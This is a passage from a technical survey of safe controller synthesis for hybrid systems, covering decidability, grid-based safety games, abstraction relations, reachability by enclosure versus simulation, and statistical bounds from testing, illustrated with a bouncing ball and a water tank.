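The proof replaces differential equations with many short straight steps and a bound on the total error. Because the target is open, the error margin fits inside it when the steps are small enough. This leaves a statement of ordinary real arithmetic, which an algorithm can decide. Unlike dReach, the method needs no limit on the time or number of jumps before the system reaches the target.

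A search through all proofs will therefore eventually confirm every true statement of this kind. If a system can fail in a way that can be expressed in the language, the search will find a proof of the failure, but if the system is safe, the search may run forever.

Safety is a statement about every run of a program, and Abou El Wafa and Platzer have to exclude loops from such statements. A loop that starts with x = 0 and keeps adding one reaches every natural number, so a statement about all its runs can express "for all natural numbers". No proof system can prove every true statement of that form. The language still allows safety statements about programs without loops that run for a bounded time. A designer can write out ten control periods in sequence and ask whether the system stays safe throughout, but not whether it stays safe forever. They leave a fuller treatment of safety to future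 work.

### Termination and running time

Even a search that must end may take impractically long. In Asarin and Bouajjani's method, a system with a small margin needs small cubes. For the bouncing ball, covering heights from 0 to 10 metres and velocities from −14 to 14 metres per second takes 2.8 million cubes with side 0.01. Another variable with a range of 10 would multiply this number by 1,000.

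Gao and colleagues show that the δ-decision problem is NP-complete for statements that use sines and exponentials and only assert that certain values exist. The problem is PSPACE-complete for statements that use differential equations and any mixture of "there is" and "for all", as is reachability for timed automata.

No computable formula can bound how long the proof search takes to prove true statements, because such a bound would solve the halting problem. A program in the restricted language can keep a machine's counters as ordinary whole numbers and replace the test C = 0 with −0.5 < C < 0.5, so "this machine halts" becomes a reachability statement in the language.

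### From verification to control

Because verification is a special case of control, the negative result carries over: safety control is also undecidable for automata with only open intervals.

Most of the positive results help only to check an existing controller. The theorems of Asarin and Bouajjani and of Abou El Wafa and Platzer, for example, concern the runs of a given system rather than the search for a strategy.

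Delta-decisions go further because they allow "there is" and "for all" to alternate. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) reviews them as a basis for control theory. A designer can express safety over two control periods by asking whether there is a first action such that, for every disturbance, there is a second action that keeps the system safe for every further disturbance. The second version of the algorithm is the right one for this question because the answer "true" proves that a safe strategy exists for the two periods. The other answer means that a slightly stricter requirement fails.

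Expressing safety forever would need infinitely many alternations between "there is an action" and "for every outcome". But if the designer proposes a bounded set W of safe states, a single statement is enough. It says that for every state in W, there is an action such that every possible outcome after one period is in W. The statement must also cover the times between decisions. If the algorithm returns "true", the controller can keep the system in W at every decision for as long as it runs. Otherwise, another choice of W may still work.

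## Turning the continuous state space into a finite game

A designer who already has a bounded set W of safe states in mind can test it with a single δ-decision. The partition method instead searches for such a set. A program divides the state space into finitely many boxes, called cells, and determines which cells the system can move to from each cell under each action. It then solves a safety game on the cells, and the winning cells together form W.

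Henzinger and Kopke's classes for rectangular automata with a fixed period work in much the same way. They give an exact result because all states in a class have the same safe actions. Under general differential equations, one state in a cell may have a safe action that its neighbour lacks. Any strategy the partition method finds is still safe, but the method may find none even when one exists.

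### Euclidean and hybrid Markov decision processes

The cell game needs a model that describes the system only at the moments when the controller makes a decision. In their paper on UPPAAL Coshy, Brorholt and colleagues use a Euclidean Markov decision process, which consists of

- a state space S, which is a closed and bounded set of points in k-dimensional space
- a finite set of actions
- a function T that assigns to each state s and action a a probability density over the next state.

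The 2023 definition by Brorholt and colleagues also includes a starting state, costs and goal states, which are needed for learning but not for the safety game.

What happens between decisions is the subject of a second model, the hybrid Markov decision process. It adds a control period P, a rule N for the immediate effect of each action, and a stochastic hybrid system. This last part consists of a flow that moves the state, a probability distribution for the time of the next jump, and another for the state after the jump. In each period, the controller picks an action a in state s, N determines the immediate effect, and the hybrid system runs for P time units, possibly with jumps on the way. Keeping only the state at the end of each period turns the hybrid process into a Euclidean one, with

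T(s, a) = the distribution of the state after P time units, starting from N(s, a).

For the bouncing ball, P is 0.1 seconds. Suppose the ball is 5 metres up and rising at 2 metres per second. Without a hit, it will be at 5.15 metres and rising at 1.02 metres per second at the player's next decision. A hit sends it down at between 5.8 and 6 metres per second, so at the next decision it will be at about 4.36 metres and falling at between 6.78 and 6.98 metres per second.

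No ordinary density function describes these outcomes, because they form a single point in the first case and a short line in the second. *Approximating Euclidean by Imprecise Markov Decision Processes* (Jaeger, Bacci and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem by letting T give the probability that the next state lies in any given set. For safety, only the set Post(s, a) of possible next states matters. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) defines the system by this set and leaves out probabilities.

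The period need not be fixed either. UPPAAL Coshy lets the system run until the controller next has a choice, however long that takes.

### Cells and the moves between them

The usual partition is a regular grid. For each dimension i, the designer chooses a width γᵢ and an offset ωᵢ, and the cells are products of the half-open intervals

[ωᵢ + pᵢγᵢ, ωᵢ + (pᵢ + 1)γᵢ) for whole numbers pᵢ.

Because the intervals include their lower ends but not their upper ones, each state s lies in exactly one cell, written [s].

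The grid turns the system into a finite graph. Cell C leads to cell C′ under action a, written C –a→ C′, if at least one state in C can land in C′:

C –a→ C′ if and only if there is a state s in C such that Post(s, a) contains a state in C′.

For example, suppose a water tank's level can be anywhere from 0 to 6 and has to stay in [1, 4). In each period, the level rises by 0.5 to 1 if the pump is on and falls by 0.5 to 1 if it is off. The partition divides the range of levels into cells of width 1. If the level starts in the cell [1, 2) and the pump is on, it ends the period in [1.5, 3), so the cell can lead to itself or to [2, 3).

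This rule ignores how likely each move is, partly because a move between cells has no single probability. If every rise between 0.5 and 1 is equally likely, a tank at level 1 has no chance of ending above 2, while a tank at level 1.6 is certain to. Both levels are in the cell [1, 2), so the probability of moving from this cell to [2, 3) can be anything from zero to one. Jaeger and colleagues keep the whole range of probabilities for each move and use these ranges to compute lower and upper bounds on the expected cost of the best strategy. For tasks with a finite time horizon, the gap between the bounds shrinks towards zero as the grid becomes finer.

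Finding a strategy that must stay safe forever does not require the ranges, because any repeated risk eventually adds up. If every decision carries a one-in-a-million chance of disaster and the controller decides ten times a second, the average time to disaster is about 28 hours. The strategy must therefore rule out every possible bad outcome, however unlikely. UPPAAL Stratego already treats timed games this way. *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, 2022) describes how the tool lets an opponent choose any random outcome with non-zero probability.

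That thesis uses a slightly different rule for transitions between cells. It counts C –a→ C′ only if the system has a positive probability of landing in C′ from some state in C, so a transition may not count if the system can reach C′ only at a single point. The resulting strategy is safe with probability one, but a run of probability zero may still violate the requirement.

### Safe cells

In the cell game, the controller chooses an action a in the current cell C, and the opponent then chooses any cell C′ such that C –a→ C′. The opponent wins as soon as play enters a cell that is not entirely inside the safe set φ.

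This game is finite, so a program can solve it by removing losing cells round by round:

K₀ = { C : C ⊆ φ },

Kᵢ₊₁ = { C in Kᵢ : for some action a, every C′ with C –a→ C′ is in Kᵢ }.

The final set K, the greatest fixed point, contains the safe cells. The most permissive strategy for the cell game allows, in each safe cell,

ν(C) = { a : every C′ with C –a→ C′ is in K }.

For the tank, three cells lie inside φ.

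| Cell | On leads to | Off leads to | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2) | [1, 2), [2, 3) | [0, 1), [1, 2) | on |
| [2, 3) | [2, 3), [3, 4) | [1, 2), [2, 3) | on, off |
| [3, 4) | [3, 4), [4, 5) | [2, 3), [3, 4) | off |

Every cell has an action that leads only to these three cells, so the first round removes nothing and all three are safe. An exact method could do no better here, because turning the pump on is actually safe at any level from 1 up to 3, turning it off is safe from 2 up to 4, and these limits happen to fall on cell edges.

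A grid that fits less well allows a learned controller fewer choices. With the two cells [1, 2.5) and [2.5, 4), the pump must be on in the lower cell, since a tank at level 1 could otherwise run down to 0, and off in the upper cell. This strategy is still safe, but the controller no longer has a choice at levels between 2 and 3.

### Why the strategy is safe for the continuous system

The controller of the real system looks up the cell that contains the current state and takes one of the actions allowed there, so its strategy is σ(s) = ν([s]). Brorholt and colleagues state the theorem that if ν is safe for the cells, then σ is safe for the continuous system.

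To prove this, let s₀a₀s₁a₁… be any run that starts in a safe cell and takes only actions that σ allows. The system moved from s₀ to s₁ under a₀, so by the definition of the cell moves, [s₀] –a₀→ [s₁]. Since ν allows a₀ in [s₀], every cell that [s₀] can lead to under a₀ is safe, including [s₁]. The same argument applies to s₁, s₂ and so on, so the run never leaves the safe cells. All these cells lie inside φ, and each allows at least one action, so the run is safe and the controller always has a move.

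The run has to start in a safe cell, as Brorholt and colleagues state explicitly in the 2024 version of the theorem. If the tank starts at level 0.5, no strategy can make the run safe.

The proof requires every real move to have a corresponding cell move, but not the reverse, so an over-approximation of the moves is enough. Adding moves that the real system cannot make may remove safe actions, but the remaining strategy is still safe. Leaving out a real move breaks the proof. For example, if a program missed the move from [1, 2) to [0, 1) with the pump off, the strategy would allow the pump to be off at level 1.2, and the tank could drop to 0.2.

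The theorem also assumes that the system stays within the grid, which is hard to ensure for the ball. In one example for UPPAAL Coshy, Brorholt and colleagues use a grid that covers heights up to 11 metres and speeds up to 13 metres per second, but a hard-hit ball can move faster. The tool sends every such ball to an extra cell that leads only to itself. By default it then reports an error, but the user can declare the extra cell safe or unsafe, or let the tool decide from samples. If the cell counts as unsafe, the strategy forbids hits that would make the ball too fast, and the theorem still applies. If it counts as safe, the strategy allows more hits, but the proof no longer covers a ball that leaves the grid and returns in a dangerous state.

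### When no cell survives

If the tank's levels are instead divided into the cells [0, 2), [2, 4) and [4, 6), only [2, 4) lies entirely inside φ. From that cell, the level can rise above 4 with the pump on, or fall to between 1 and 2 with the pump off. Levels between 1 and 2 are safe, but their cell, [0, 2), also contains unsafe levels below 1. The program therefore removes [2, 4) in the first round, and no cells are left, even though the strategy from the grid of width 1 would still keep the same tank safe.

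The position of the grid can have the same effect as its width. The cells [1, 2.5) and [2.5, 4) gave a safe strategy, but cells of the same width starting from 0 do not, because only [1.5, 3) then lies inside φ and both actions can lead out of it.

Next, suppose a stronger pump and a larger outlet change the level by 1.5 to 2 in each period. With cells of width 1, the iteration runs as follows.

| Cell | On leads to | Off leads to | Removed in |
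|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2) | [2, 3), [3, 4) | levels below 1 | round 2 |
| [2, 3) | [3, 4), [4, 5) | [0, 1), [1, 2) | round 1 |
| [3, 4) | levels above 4 | [1, 2), [2, 3) | round 2 |

The first round eliminates the middle cell because either action there can lead directly to a violation. The next round eliminates the other two cells because, in each, the only action that avoids an immediate violation can lead to the middle cell.

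This time no safe strategy exists for the real tank either. From any level in [2, 3), a rise or fall of 2 violates the requirement. From [1, 1.5) the pump has to be on, and a rise of 1.5 takes the level into [2, 3). From [3.5, 4) the pump has to be off, and a fall of 1.5 takes the level into the same range. The remaining levels are [1.5, 2), from which a rise of 2 leads to [3.5, 4), and [3, 3.5), from which a fall of 2 leads to [1, 1.5). So the opponent can force a violation within three periods from any starting level.

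The program returns the same empty set for a tank that a simple strategy keeps safe and for one that no strategy can keep safe. An empty set alone therefore does not show whether the system has no safe strategy or the result is only due to the grid. Settling that requires a separate argument, such as the one above.

Brorholt encountered this in a less artificial problem. A walker has to cover a distance of 1 before time 1. A fast move covers 0.17 and takes 0.05, a slow one covers 0.10 and takes 0.12, and each of these values can be off by up to 0.04 in either direction. Moving fast every time is safe, because in the worst case each move covers 0.13 and takes 0.09, so eight moves are enough and take at most 0.72. Yet the computed strategy allowed no action at the start when the cells were 0.1 or 0.05 wide, though it allowed at least one action when they were 0.02 wide.

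The failure comes from rounding. The program tracks only which cell the walker is in, so before every move it has to allow for the worst position in that cell. With cells of width 0.1, it rounds the guaranteed distance of 0.13 down to one cell, or 0.1, and the maximum time of 0.09 up to one cell as well. The walker then appears to need ten moves, and time may run out during the tenth. With cells of width 0.02, a fast move gains at least six cells in distance, or 0.12, and takes at most five in time, or 0.1. Nine moves are then enough, and the last ends before time 1.

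Rounding states to grid cells can leave no safe cells, even in a system that needs no control. Brorholt and colleagues consider a point that circles the origin at a constant distance, with a disc-shaped obstacle at the centre. A point that starts outside the obstacle never hits it. But on a grid of width 1, the obstacle makes the four cells around the origin unsafe. With their period of 1.2 time units, a point at (1, 0.5) moves to about (0.83, −0.75), which is in one of these four cells, so the cell it started in is unsafe too. Repeating this argument rules out every cell.

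### Violations between decisions

A run of a Euclidean Markov decision process, like the fixed-period runs that Cassez and colleagues define, contains only the states at the decisions, so the soundness theorem covers only those states. Suppose the tank's level can both rise and fall within a period, but never faster than 1 unit per period. The controller turns the pump on when the level is 1, but the pump starts late, so the level falls to 0.75 before rising to 1.5. At the next decision the level is half a unit higher, as the model requires, and the run counts as safe even though the tank was below its limit for half the period.

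The bouncing ball does not have this problem, because once the ball is dead it remains dead. For other systems, a designer can get the same effect by adding an error location to the automaton. The tank's automaton would enter Alarm when the level left [1, 4) and would never leave it, and φ would exclude Alarm. A cell then consists of a location and a box, and computing the cell moves requires following the whole trajectory, not just finding its end point.

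For the tank with the late pump, the recorded violations mean that the cell [1, 2) can now lead to Alarm with the pump on, and [3, 4) can with the pump off, so the grid of width 1 has no safe cells left. With cells a quarter of a unit wide, every level from 1.25 up to 3.75 is safe.

Alternatively, the designer can leave the automaton alone and tighten the requirement at the decisions, as for rectangular automata. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, by Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), allows for such a tightening, and *Scalable and Approximation-free Symbolic Control for Unknown Euler-Lagrange Systems* (2025) gives a formula for one class of systems. The margin is

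ūh/2 + η,

where ū is the bound on the input, h is the period and η is the rounding error of the grid. If the input is a speed, the first term is easy to explain. No moment is more than half a period from a decision, so the state is never more than ūh/2 away from a state that the controller has checked. For the tank this comes to half a unit, so the level would have to be in [1.5, 3.5) at every decision. The controller can achieve this by turning the pump on below 2.5 and off from 2.5 upwards. The margin is simpler than an error location but also more cautious, since it rules out levels such as 1.3 that are in fact safe.

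Researchers disagree about how much these violations matter. *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) defines safety only at the times when the controller makes a decision, and argues that at high sampling rates a violation between decisions may have no consequences and may not even be detectable. Yu and Dimarogonas (2019), in *Approximately symbolic models for a class of continuous-time nonlinear systems*, object that methods that divide up both space and time may fail to guarantee safety in continuous time, and they divide up only space. Defining safety only at decision times is reasonable for a water level with some slack above the limit, but poorly suited to collisions, where a brief violation is enough to cause the damage.

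### What abstraction-based control adds

Control theorists were building finite models of continuous systems before anyone called the resulting strategies shields. In this approach, called abstraction-based control, a designer replaces the system with a finite model, solves the control problem there, and translates the controller back to the original system. A mathematical relation between the states of the two systems justifies the last step. The theorem about cells is a simple case of this, and the general theory shows how far it extends.

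**Feedback refinement relations.** Reissig and colleagues introduced the relation that fits the grid most closely. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) gives a short version of the definition. Let H be a map from the states of the real system to the states of the finite model. It is a feedback refinement relation if, for every real state x,

- every action available in H(x) is also available in x
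- whenever such an action can take the real system from x to x′, it can take the model from H(x) to H(x′).

If H assigns each state to its cell, the second condition requires a cell move for every real move, which is exactly the property the soundness proof used. The first condition covers systems in which some actions are not always available.

Reissig and colleagues prove that a controller that meets a requirement on the model then also meets it on the real system. This holds for any requirement on the sequence of actions and states at the decision times, not only for safety. For example, a designer could require the level in a tank to stay within its limits and to rise above 3 again and again.

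The translated controller also remains simple. Under an older relation, alternating simulation, the real controller may have to replace the model's action with a different one that depends on the exact state. It may also have to run the finite model alongside the system, and such a model can have millions of states and billions of moves. Under a feedback refinement relation, the controller needs only the current cell. Reissig and colleagues show that the conditions above are both necessary and sufficient for every controller for the model to work on the real system in this way.

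Their theory also accounts for inaccurate sensors. Suppose the tank's sensor can be off by 0.1. At level 1.95 it may read 2.05, and the strategy from the grid of width 1 then allows the pump to be off, so the level can drop to 0.95. To allow for this error, each cell must include every level that could produce a reading in it, which makes the cells overlap. The middle cell then covers levels from 1.9 to 3.1. Neither action is safe for all of these levels, so the grid of width 1 no longer gives a safe strategy. Sorting readings into cells of width 0.1 makes a safe strategy possible again. It allows the pump to be on for readings from 1.1 up to 2.7 and off for readings from 2.3 up to 3.9. Reissig and colleagues conclude that a method cannot be robust if it assigns each measurement to exactly one cell without allowing for such errors.

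If a designer can solve a control problem with any model that satisfies the relation, then under a mild technical condition the designer can also solve it with a model whose states are overlapping cells.

**Approximate bisimulation.** None of this makes an empty answer informative, because a feedback refinement relation works in only one direction. Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*, identify the same drawback in earlier work and use a relation that works in both. Two systems are ε-bisimilar if their states can be paired so that

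- paired states are at most ε apart
- for every move of either system, the other has a move that leads to another pair.

Pola and colleagues show that such a model exists if the system is incrementally stable, which means roughly that two runs under the same input converge wherever they start. Let τ be the period, η the spacing of the grid and μ the spacing of the inputs. The condition is

β(ε, τ) + γ(μ) + η/2 ≤ ε.

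The first term bounds how far apart two runs are after one period if they start ε apart. The other two bound the errors from rounding the input and the state. The model stays accurate indefinitely because the runs converge enough in each period to offset the new rounding errors.

The paper's example, a pendulum with friction, uses ε = 0.25, a period of 2 seconds and a grid spacing of 0.4. The three terms are about 0.024, 0.024 and 0.2, which add up to just under ε. Because friction removes most of the error in each period, a model with only 25 states is enough.

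Pola and colleagues conclude that a controller exists for the original system if and only if one exists for the model. For safety, this equivalence holds up to the precision ε. A strategy that keeps the model at least ε inside the safe set also works for the original system. If no strategy can keep the model even within ε of the safe set, the original system has no safe strategy.

This result requires incremental stability. In the unstable system x′ = x, any two runs move apart exponentially, and Pola and colleagues prove that no grid gives an ε-bisimilar model of it, however large ε is. The tank is not incrementally stable either. Two levels that rise or fall by the same amount in every period stay the same distance apart, so the dynamics do not shrink rounding errors.

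In an uncertain environment, ordinary bisimulation is too weak because matching a move may depend on a particular disturbance, which the controller cannot choose. *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2007) points out that strategies from a model based on ordinary bisimulation do not carry over to a system with disturbances. It therefore uses an alternating version of bisimulation, similar to the relation that Dima and colleagues use to carry strategies between games, and proves that suitable models exist for incrementally stable systems. These models are easy to compute for stable linear systems, but the proof for nonlinear systems does not provide a practical way to construct them.

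## Finding which cells can be reached: rigorous enclosures and simulation

To solve the cell game, a program needs the set of cells that the system can reach within one period from each cell under each action. This reachability problem is undecidable for hybrid systems in general, and the program has to solve it many times. The finest grid that Brorholt and colleagues used for the bouncing ball in 2023 has 3.6 million cells of width 0.01, so with two actions the program needs 7.2 million sets of successors.

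Practical methods find the reachable cells only approximately. A program can enclose all possible successors in a slightly larger set, which may add moves that the system cannot make. It can also simulate the system from a few points in each cell, which is faster but may miss real moves. Under the soundness theorem for cell games, extra moves never make a strategy unsafe, but the proof fails if even one real move is missing.

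### The question as a formula

A ball in free flight that starts at height p with velocity v is, after t seconds, at

F((p, v), t) = (p + vt − 4.905t², v − 9.81t).

With a control period of P = 0.1, cell C leads to cell C′ without a hit if and only if there is a state (p, v) in C such that

F((p, v), P) is in C′,

or there are β in [0.85, 0.97], t′ ≤ P and v′ such that

F((p, v), t′) = (0, v′) and F((0, −βv′), P − t′) is in C′.

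The top line applies if the ball stays in the air. Otherwise the ball reaches the ground at time t′ with velocity v′, loses some speed in the bounce and flies on for the rest of the period. The formula assumes at most one bounce per period. This is true if the ball leaves the ground at more than about 0.49 metres per second, because it then stays in the air for at least 0.1 seconds.

The formula contains only polynomials, so Alfred Tarski's algorithm for real arithmetic can decide whether it is true. The algorithm uses quantifier elimination, rewriting the formula step by step until no "there is" remains. Brorholt and colleagues point out that this may take doubly exponential time, and that the problem can become undecidable if the dynamics involve trigonometric functions. A δ-decision procedure would avoid the undecidability but allow false alarms, and the program would still have to run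 it millions of times.

Quantifier elimination proved impractical even for the ball. In the 2022 thesis, Brorholt eliminated the quantifiers for a ball in free flight but could not do so by hand once the ball might bounce. The mathematics program Maple did not find a usable answer either, and its intermediate equations ran to hundreds of lines.

### Three answers for one cell

Free flight is simple enough to compare the exact answer with both kinds of approximation. Take a grid of width 0.5 and the cell with heights from 5 to 5.5 metres and velocities from 0 to 0.5 metres per second. Without a hit, the ball's next height is p + 0.1v − 0.049 and its next velocity is v − 0.981. The possible next states fill a parallelogram with the corners

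(4.951, −0.981), (5.451, −0.981), (5.001, −0.481) and (5.501, −0.481).

The smallest box around this parallelogram touches six cells. Simulating the ball from the four corners of the starting cell finds four of them.

| Next height | Next velocity | Can the ball get there? | Touched by the box | Found from the corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 to 5 | −1 to −0.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 to 5.5 | −1 to −0.5 | yes | yes | yes |
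| 5.5 to 6 | −1 to −0.5 | no | yes | no |
| 4.5 to 5 | −0.5 to 0 | yes | yes | no |
| 5 to 5.5 | −0.5 to 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5.5 to 6 | −0.5 to 0 | yes | yes | yes |

The box adds a cell that the ball cannot enter. To end above 5.5 metres, the ball must start with a velocity above 0.4905, so its next velocity is above −0.5. If the extra cell is losing, the strategy will forbid waiting even where waiting is safe.

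The corner simulations miss a cell that the ball can enter only from a height just above 5 metres and a velocity between 0.481 and 0.4905. Evenly spaced starting points all miss this range until there are 28 per dimension, or 784 per cell. If the missed cell is losing and the others are not, the strategy will allow the player to wait when waiting can lose the ball.

### Enclosing every successor

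*TIRA* (2019), a toolbox for reachability analysis, computes a box that contains all successors of each cell under each input. One of its methods works for any system whose partial derivatives have known bounds.

*JuliaReach* (Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that works with general convex sets, which can fit a slanted shape such as the parallelogram more closely than a box can. For a hybrid automaton, a tool of this type divides the period into short time steps and encloses all the states the system can be in during each step. If an enclosure touches a guard, the tool applies the jump to the part that touches it and continues from there. Brorholt and colleagues treated the ball's random outcomes as arbitrary, so the enclosure covered every β between 0.85 and 0.97. They needed steps of 0.001 seconds, or 100 steps per period.

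Another approach simulates a single run and bounds how far its neighbours can stray from it. *Control Synthesis of Nonlinear Sampled Switched Systems using Euler's Method* (2017) does this for differential equations x′ = f(x) that are one-sided Lipschitz. This means that for some constant λ and all states x and y,

⟨f(y) − f(x), y − x⟩ ≤ λ|y − x|²,

where the angle brackets denote the scalar product. Two runs that start at distance r are then at most re^(λt) apart after time t. For the thermostat with the heater off, λ is −0.1, so the runs approach each other. Euler's method computes a run in small steps of length h by replacing x with x + hf(x), and the paper uses λ to bound the resulting error. A program can therefore simulate the centre of a cell and draw a ball around the end point that is large enough for both the spread of the cell and the numerical error.

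*Guaranteed Control of Sampled Switched Systems using Semi-Lagrangian Schemes* (Le Coënt and Fribourg, 2019) uses such bounds to keep the exact runs inside the safe set at every moment up to a fixed time, including between decisions. Kim Larsen and colleagues had earlier used a set-based Euler method to compute a safe strategy and train a controller within it. Brorholt and colleagues note that this work covered continuous systems, while their own sampling method also handles jumps such as the ball's bounce.

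Any strategy that wins the cell game with enclosures is provably safe for the model, but there may be none.

### Simulating from a few points

Brorholt and colleagues instead use what they call the barbaric method, a term they credit to the computer scientist Oded Maler. For each cell C and action a, the program

1. places n evenly spaced points per dimension in C, which makes nᵏ points in k dimensions
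2. applies a at each point
3. simulates the system for one period
4. records the cell in which each simulation ends.

Brorholt and colleagues' tool UPPAAL Coshy places the outermost points on the edges of the cell, and moves those on the upper edges slightly inwards because a cell does not include its upper edges. It uses the same points to check whether a cell lies inside the safe set φ. This check is exact for the ball, because φ depends only on whether the automaton is in Stop, and all states in a cell share one location.

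If the simulator is numerically sound, every recorded move is real, but the program may have missed others. The recorded moves are therefore an under-approximation, and the soundness theorem does not apply to the resulting strategy. Brorholt and colleagues argue that the strategy may still be safe in practice because the under-approximation can be very accurate. They add that the cell game often tolerates small errors, because the strategy must already handle the worst-case position of the system within a cell.

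A negative answer from the sampled game, however, is reliable, because the opponent in the exact cell game has all the recorded moves and perhaps more. A starting state that loses with the recorded moves therefore also loses in the exact game on the same grid. With enclosures, the positive answer is the reliable one. *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (2025) computes an under- and an over-approximation of the reachable cells. If the starting state wins with the larger set of moves, a safe strategy exists, and if it loses with the smaller set, that grid has none. When the two results differ, settling the question requires more data or a finer grid.

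Brorholt's thesis compared two ball strategies on a grid of 520,000 cells, one based on 16 points per cell and the other on 256. They differed in only 88 cells, and the 256-point strategy was more restrictive. This suggests that 256 points are nearly enough, though both strategies could still be missing the same moves.

### Random outcomes

A simulation also has to choose a value for anything random, such as the speed the ball loses in a bounce. In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues suggested two ways to choose it. The program can treat the random quantity as an extra dimension and try n values of it at each point, or, if one value is always the worst, it can use only that value. For the ball, they assumed the greatest possible loss of energy at every bounce and hit.

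The worst-case shortcut needs a justification specific to each system. For the ball, it assumes that keeping more speed is never worse. This is plausible, but timing also matters. Brorholt's strategy for the ball has a staircase-shaped boundary. The thesis suggests this may be because the player can hit only every 0.1 seconds and may get no good opportunity during some arcs.

In UPPAAL Coshy, the simulator draws random values from their distribution, and the user chooses the number m of draws at each point. Brorholt and colleagues had set up systematic sampling by hand for each model, and they found it difficult to detect every source of randomness automatically in UPPAAL's rich modelling language. Repeated draws also work for distributions with no upper or lower limit, but Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that this method may miss rare outcomes.

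The example of the walker who has to cover a distance before time runs out uses n = 4 and m = 20, which gives 16 points and 320 simulations for each cell and action. The distance and duration of a move are each uniformly distributed over a range. The chance that one draw falls in the worst tenth of both ranges is 1 in 100, so the probability that all 320 simulations miss this corner is 0.99³²⁰, or about 4 per cent. With 40,000 cells, this would happen in many of them. Treating the distance and duration as two extra dimensions with four values each would take 4⁴ = 256 simulations and would always include the extremes.

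### Nineteen minutes against forty-one hours

In the 2023 study, Brorholt and colleagues computed strategies for the ball with both methods. They tested the sampled strategies with a player that chose at random among the allowed actions for a million episodes. Safety depends more on the strategy with a random player than with a learned one, which might avoid danger on its own.

| Cell width | Method | Time | Result |
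|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | simulation, n = 2 | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | simulation, n = 4 | 2 min 14 s | no violation in the test |
| 0.01 | simulation, n = 2 | 16 min 49 s | no violation in the test |
| 0.01 | simulation, n = 4 | 19 min | no violation in the test |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | starting state rejected |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | proved safe |

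At width 0.01, simulation with n = 4 was about 130 times faster than the successful JuliaReach computation. The two strategies largely agreed, though JuliaReach's was slightly more cautious. At width 0.02, JuliaReach could not prove that a safe strategy exists, but simulation found a strategy even with 16 points per dimension. The study therefore leaves open whether the exact cell game on this grid has a safe strategy.

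The rejection with the coarser time step was a false alarm, because the finer step proved that a safe strategy exists on the same grid. The looser enclosures from the coarser step must have added moves that the ball cannot make. A user who had run only the coarser version would have waited a day without learning whether the ball could be controlled safely.

Brorholt and colleagues note that the comparison favours JuliaReach, because the ball's motion between bounces is linear and enclosures are harder to compute for nonlinear equations. But a designer needs to compute the strategy only once for each model. Forty-one hours for 7.2 million sets is about 20 milliseconds per set, and because the sets do not depend on one another, a hundred processors could in principle finish in about half an hour. For a system with two variables, a proof may be worth that much computing time.

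Simulation was also slow for larger models. Computing the strategy for an oil pump model with 1.1 million cells took 5 hours and 23 minutes with n = 4.

### How many moves the samples miss

Brorholt and colleagues also measured what share of the ball's real moves they had found by sampling. They drew 10⁸ random states, with heights up to 15 metres and speeds up to 15 metres per second, simulated a random action from each, and checked whether the program had recorded the resulting move between cells. With three points per dimension and cells no wider than 1, it had recorded more than 99 per cent of the moves. Smaller cells also improved accuracy, but less than more points did.

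This figure weights each move by how often it occurs, but an opponent in the safety game may pick the rarest one. A 120-second run contains 1,200 decisions, so if 1 per cent of its moves were missing from the program's list, the ball would make about 12 unrecorded moves. Most of them would probably do no harm, because they would lead to winning cells. Safety depends on how many of the missing moves lead from a winning cell to a losing one, and the accuracy test does not measure this.

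In one experiment, a voltage converter had to keep its output within half a volt of 15 volts. With cells of width 0.05, the program found a strategy for n = 2, and a million test runs produced no violation. With more points (n = 3 and n = 4) on the same grid, it rejected the starting state. By the argument about negative answers, the exact cell game on this grid must reject it too. The program therefore found a strategy for n = 2 only because it had missed some moves.

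That strategy may still be safe for the converter. With cells of width 0.02 or 0.01, the program found strategies for all three values of n, so the coarse grid was probably too pessimistic. The missing moves may have happened to cancel out this pessimism. But a designer who had tried only n = 2 would have seen the strategy pass its test, with no sign that the cell game behind it was wrong. A designer can check for this by repeating the computation with a larger n, which here would have taken less than two minutes.

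### What a clean test shows

Suppose each test run violates the safety requirement with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that N runs all succeed is then (1 − q)ᴺ. The usual two-sided 99 per cent confidence interval leaves half a per cent on each side, so after N clean runs its upper end is the value of q for which

(1 − q)ᴺ = 0.005, or about q = 5.3/N.

A one-sided bound would be slightly lower, about 4.6/N. If a million runs produce no violation, the probability of a violation is therefore at most about 5 in a million. The next table compares the two-sided bound with the intervals in Brorholt and colleagues' two papers.

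| Test | Clean runs | Calculated bound | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, ball | 1,000,000 | at least 99.9995% safe | at least 99.9999% |
| 2023, other three models | 1,000,000 | at least 99.9995% safe | at least 99.9995% |
| Coshy, learned ball strategy | 10,000 | at most 0.00053 unsafe | at most 0.00053 |
| Coshy, all four models | 10,000 | at least 99.947% safe | at least 99.47% |

The figure printed for the ball in 2023 is about five times stronger than a million runs can support, and would need about 5.3 million runs. The 99.47 per cent in the Coshy paper appears to be missing a 9 and should read 99.947. The printed figure is true, but ten times weaker than the test supports.

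These bounds apply to whole runs. If a 120-second game fails with a probability of 5.3 in a million, continuous play leads to a failure about once every 260 days on average. A million runs without a failure cannot rule out this rate.

The bound also applies only to the controller that was tested. A random player hits the ball often, so the ball may spend little time near the edge of the winning set. A learner penalized for every hit has an incentive to wait until the last allowed moment, which could bring the ball near that edge. The learner would therefore need a separate test, as would any change to the model, such as a bouncier ball or a slower sensor.

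The chance of error also grows with the number of tests. The 2023 tables contain 20 clean results, each with 99 per cent confidence, so the chance that at least one of these intervals is wrong could be as high as 20 per cent, the sum of the individual risks. To have 99 per cent confidence in all 20 intervals together, each would need 99.95 per cent confidence.

### Adding error bounds to simulations

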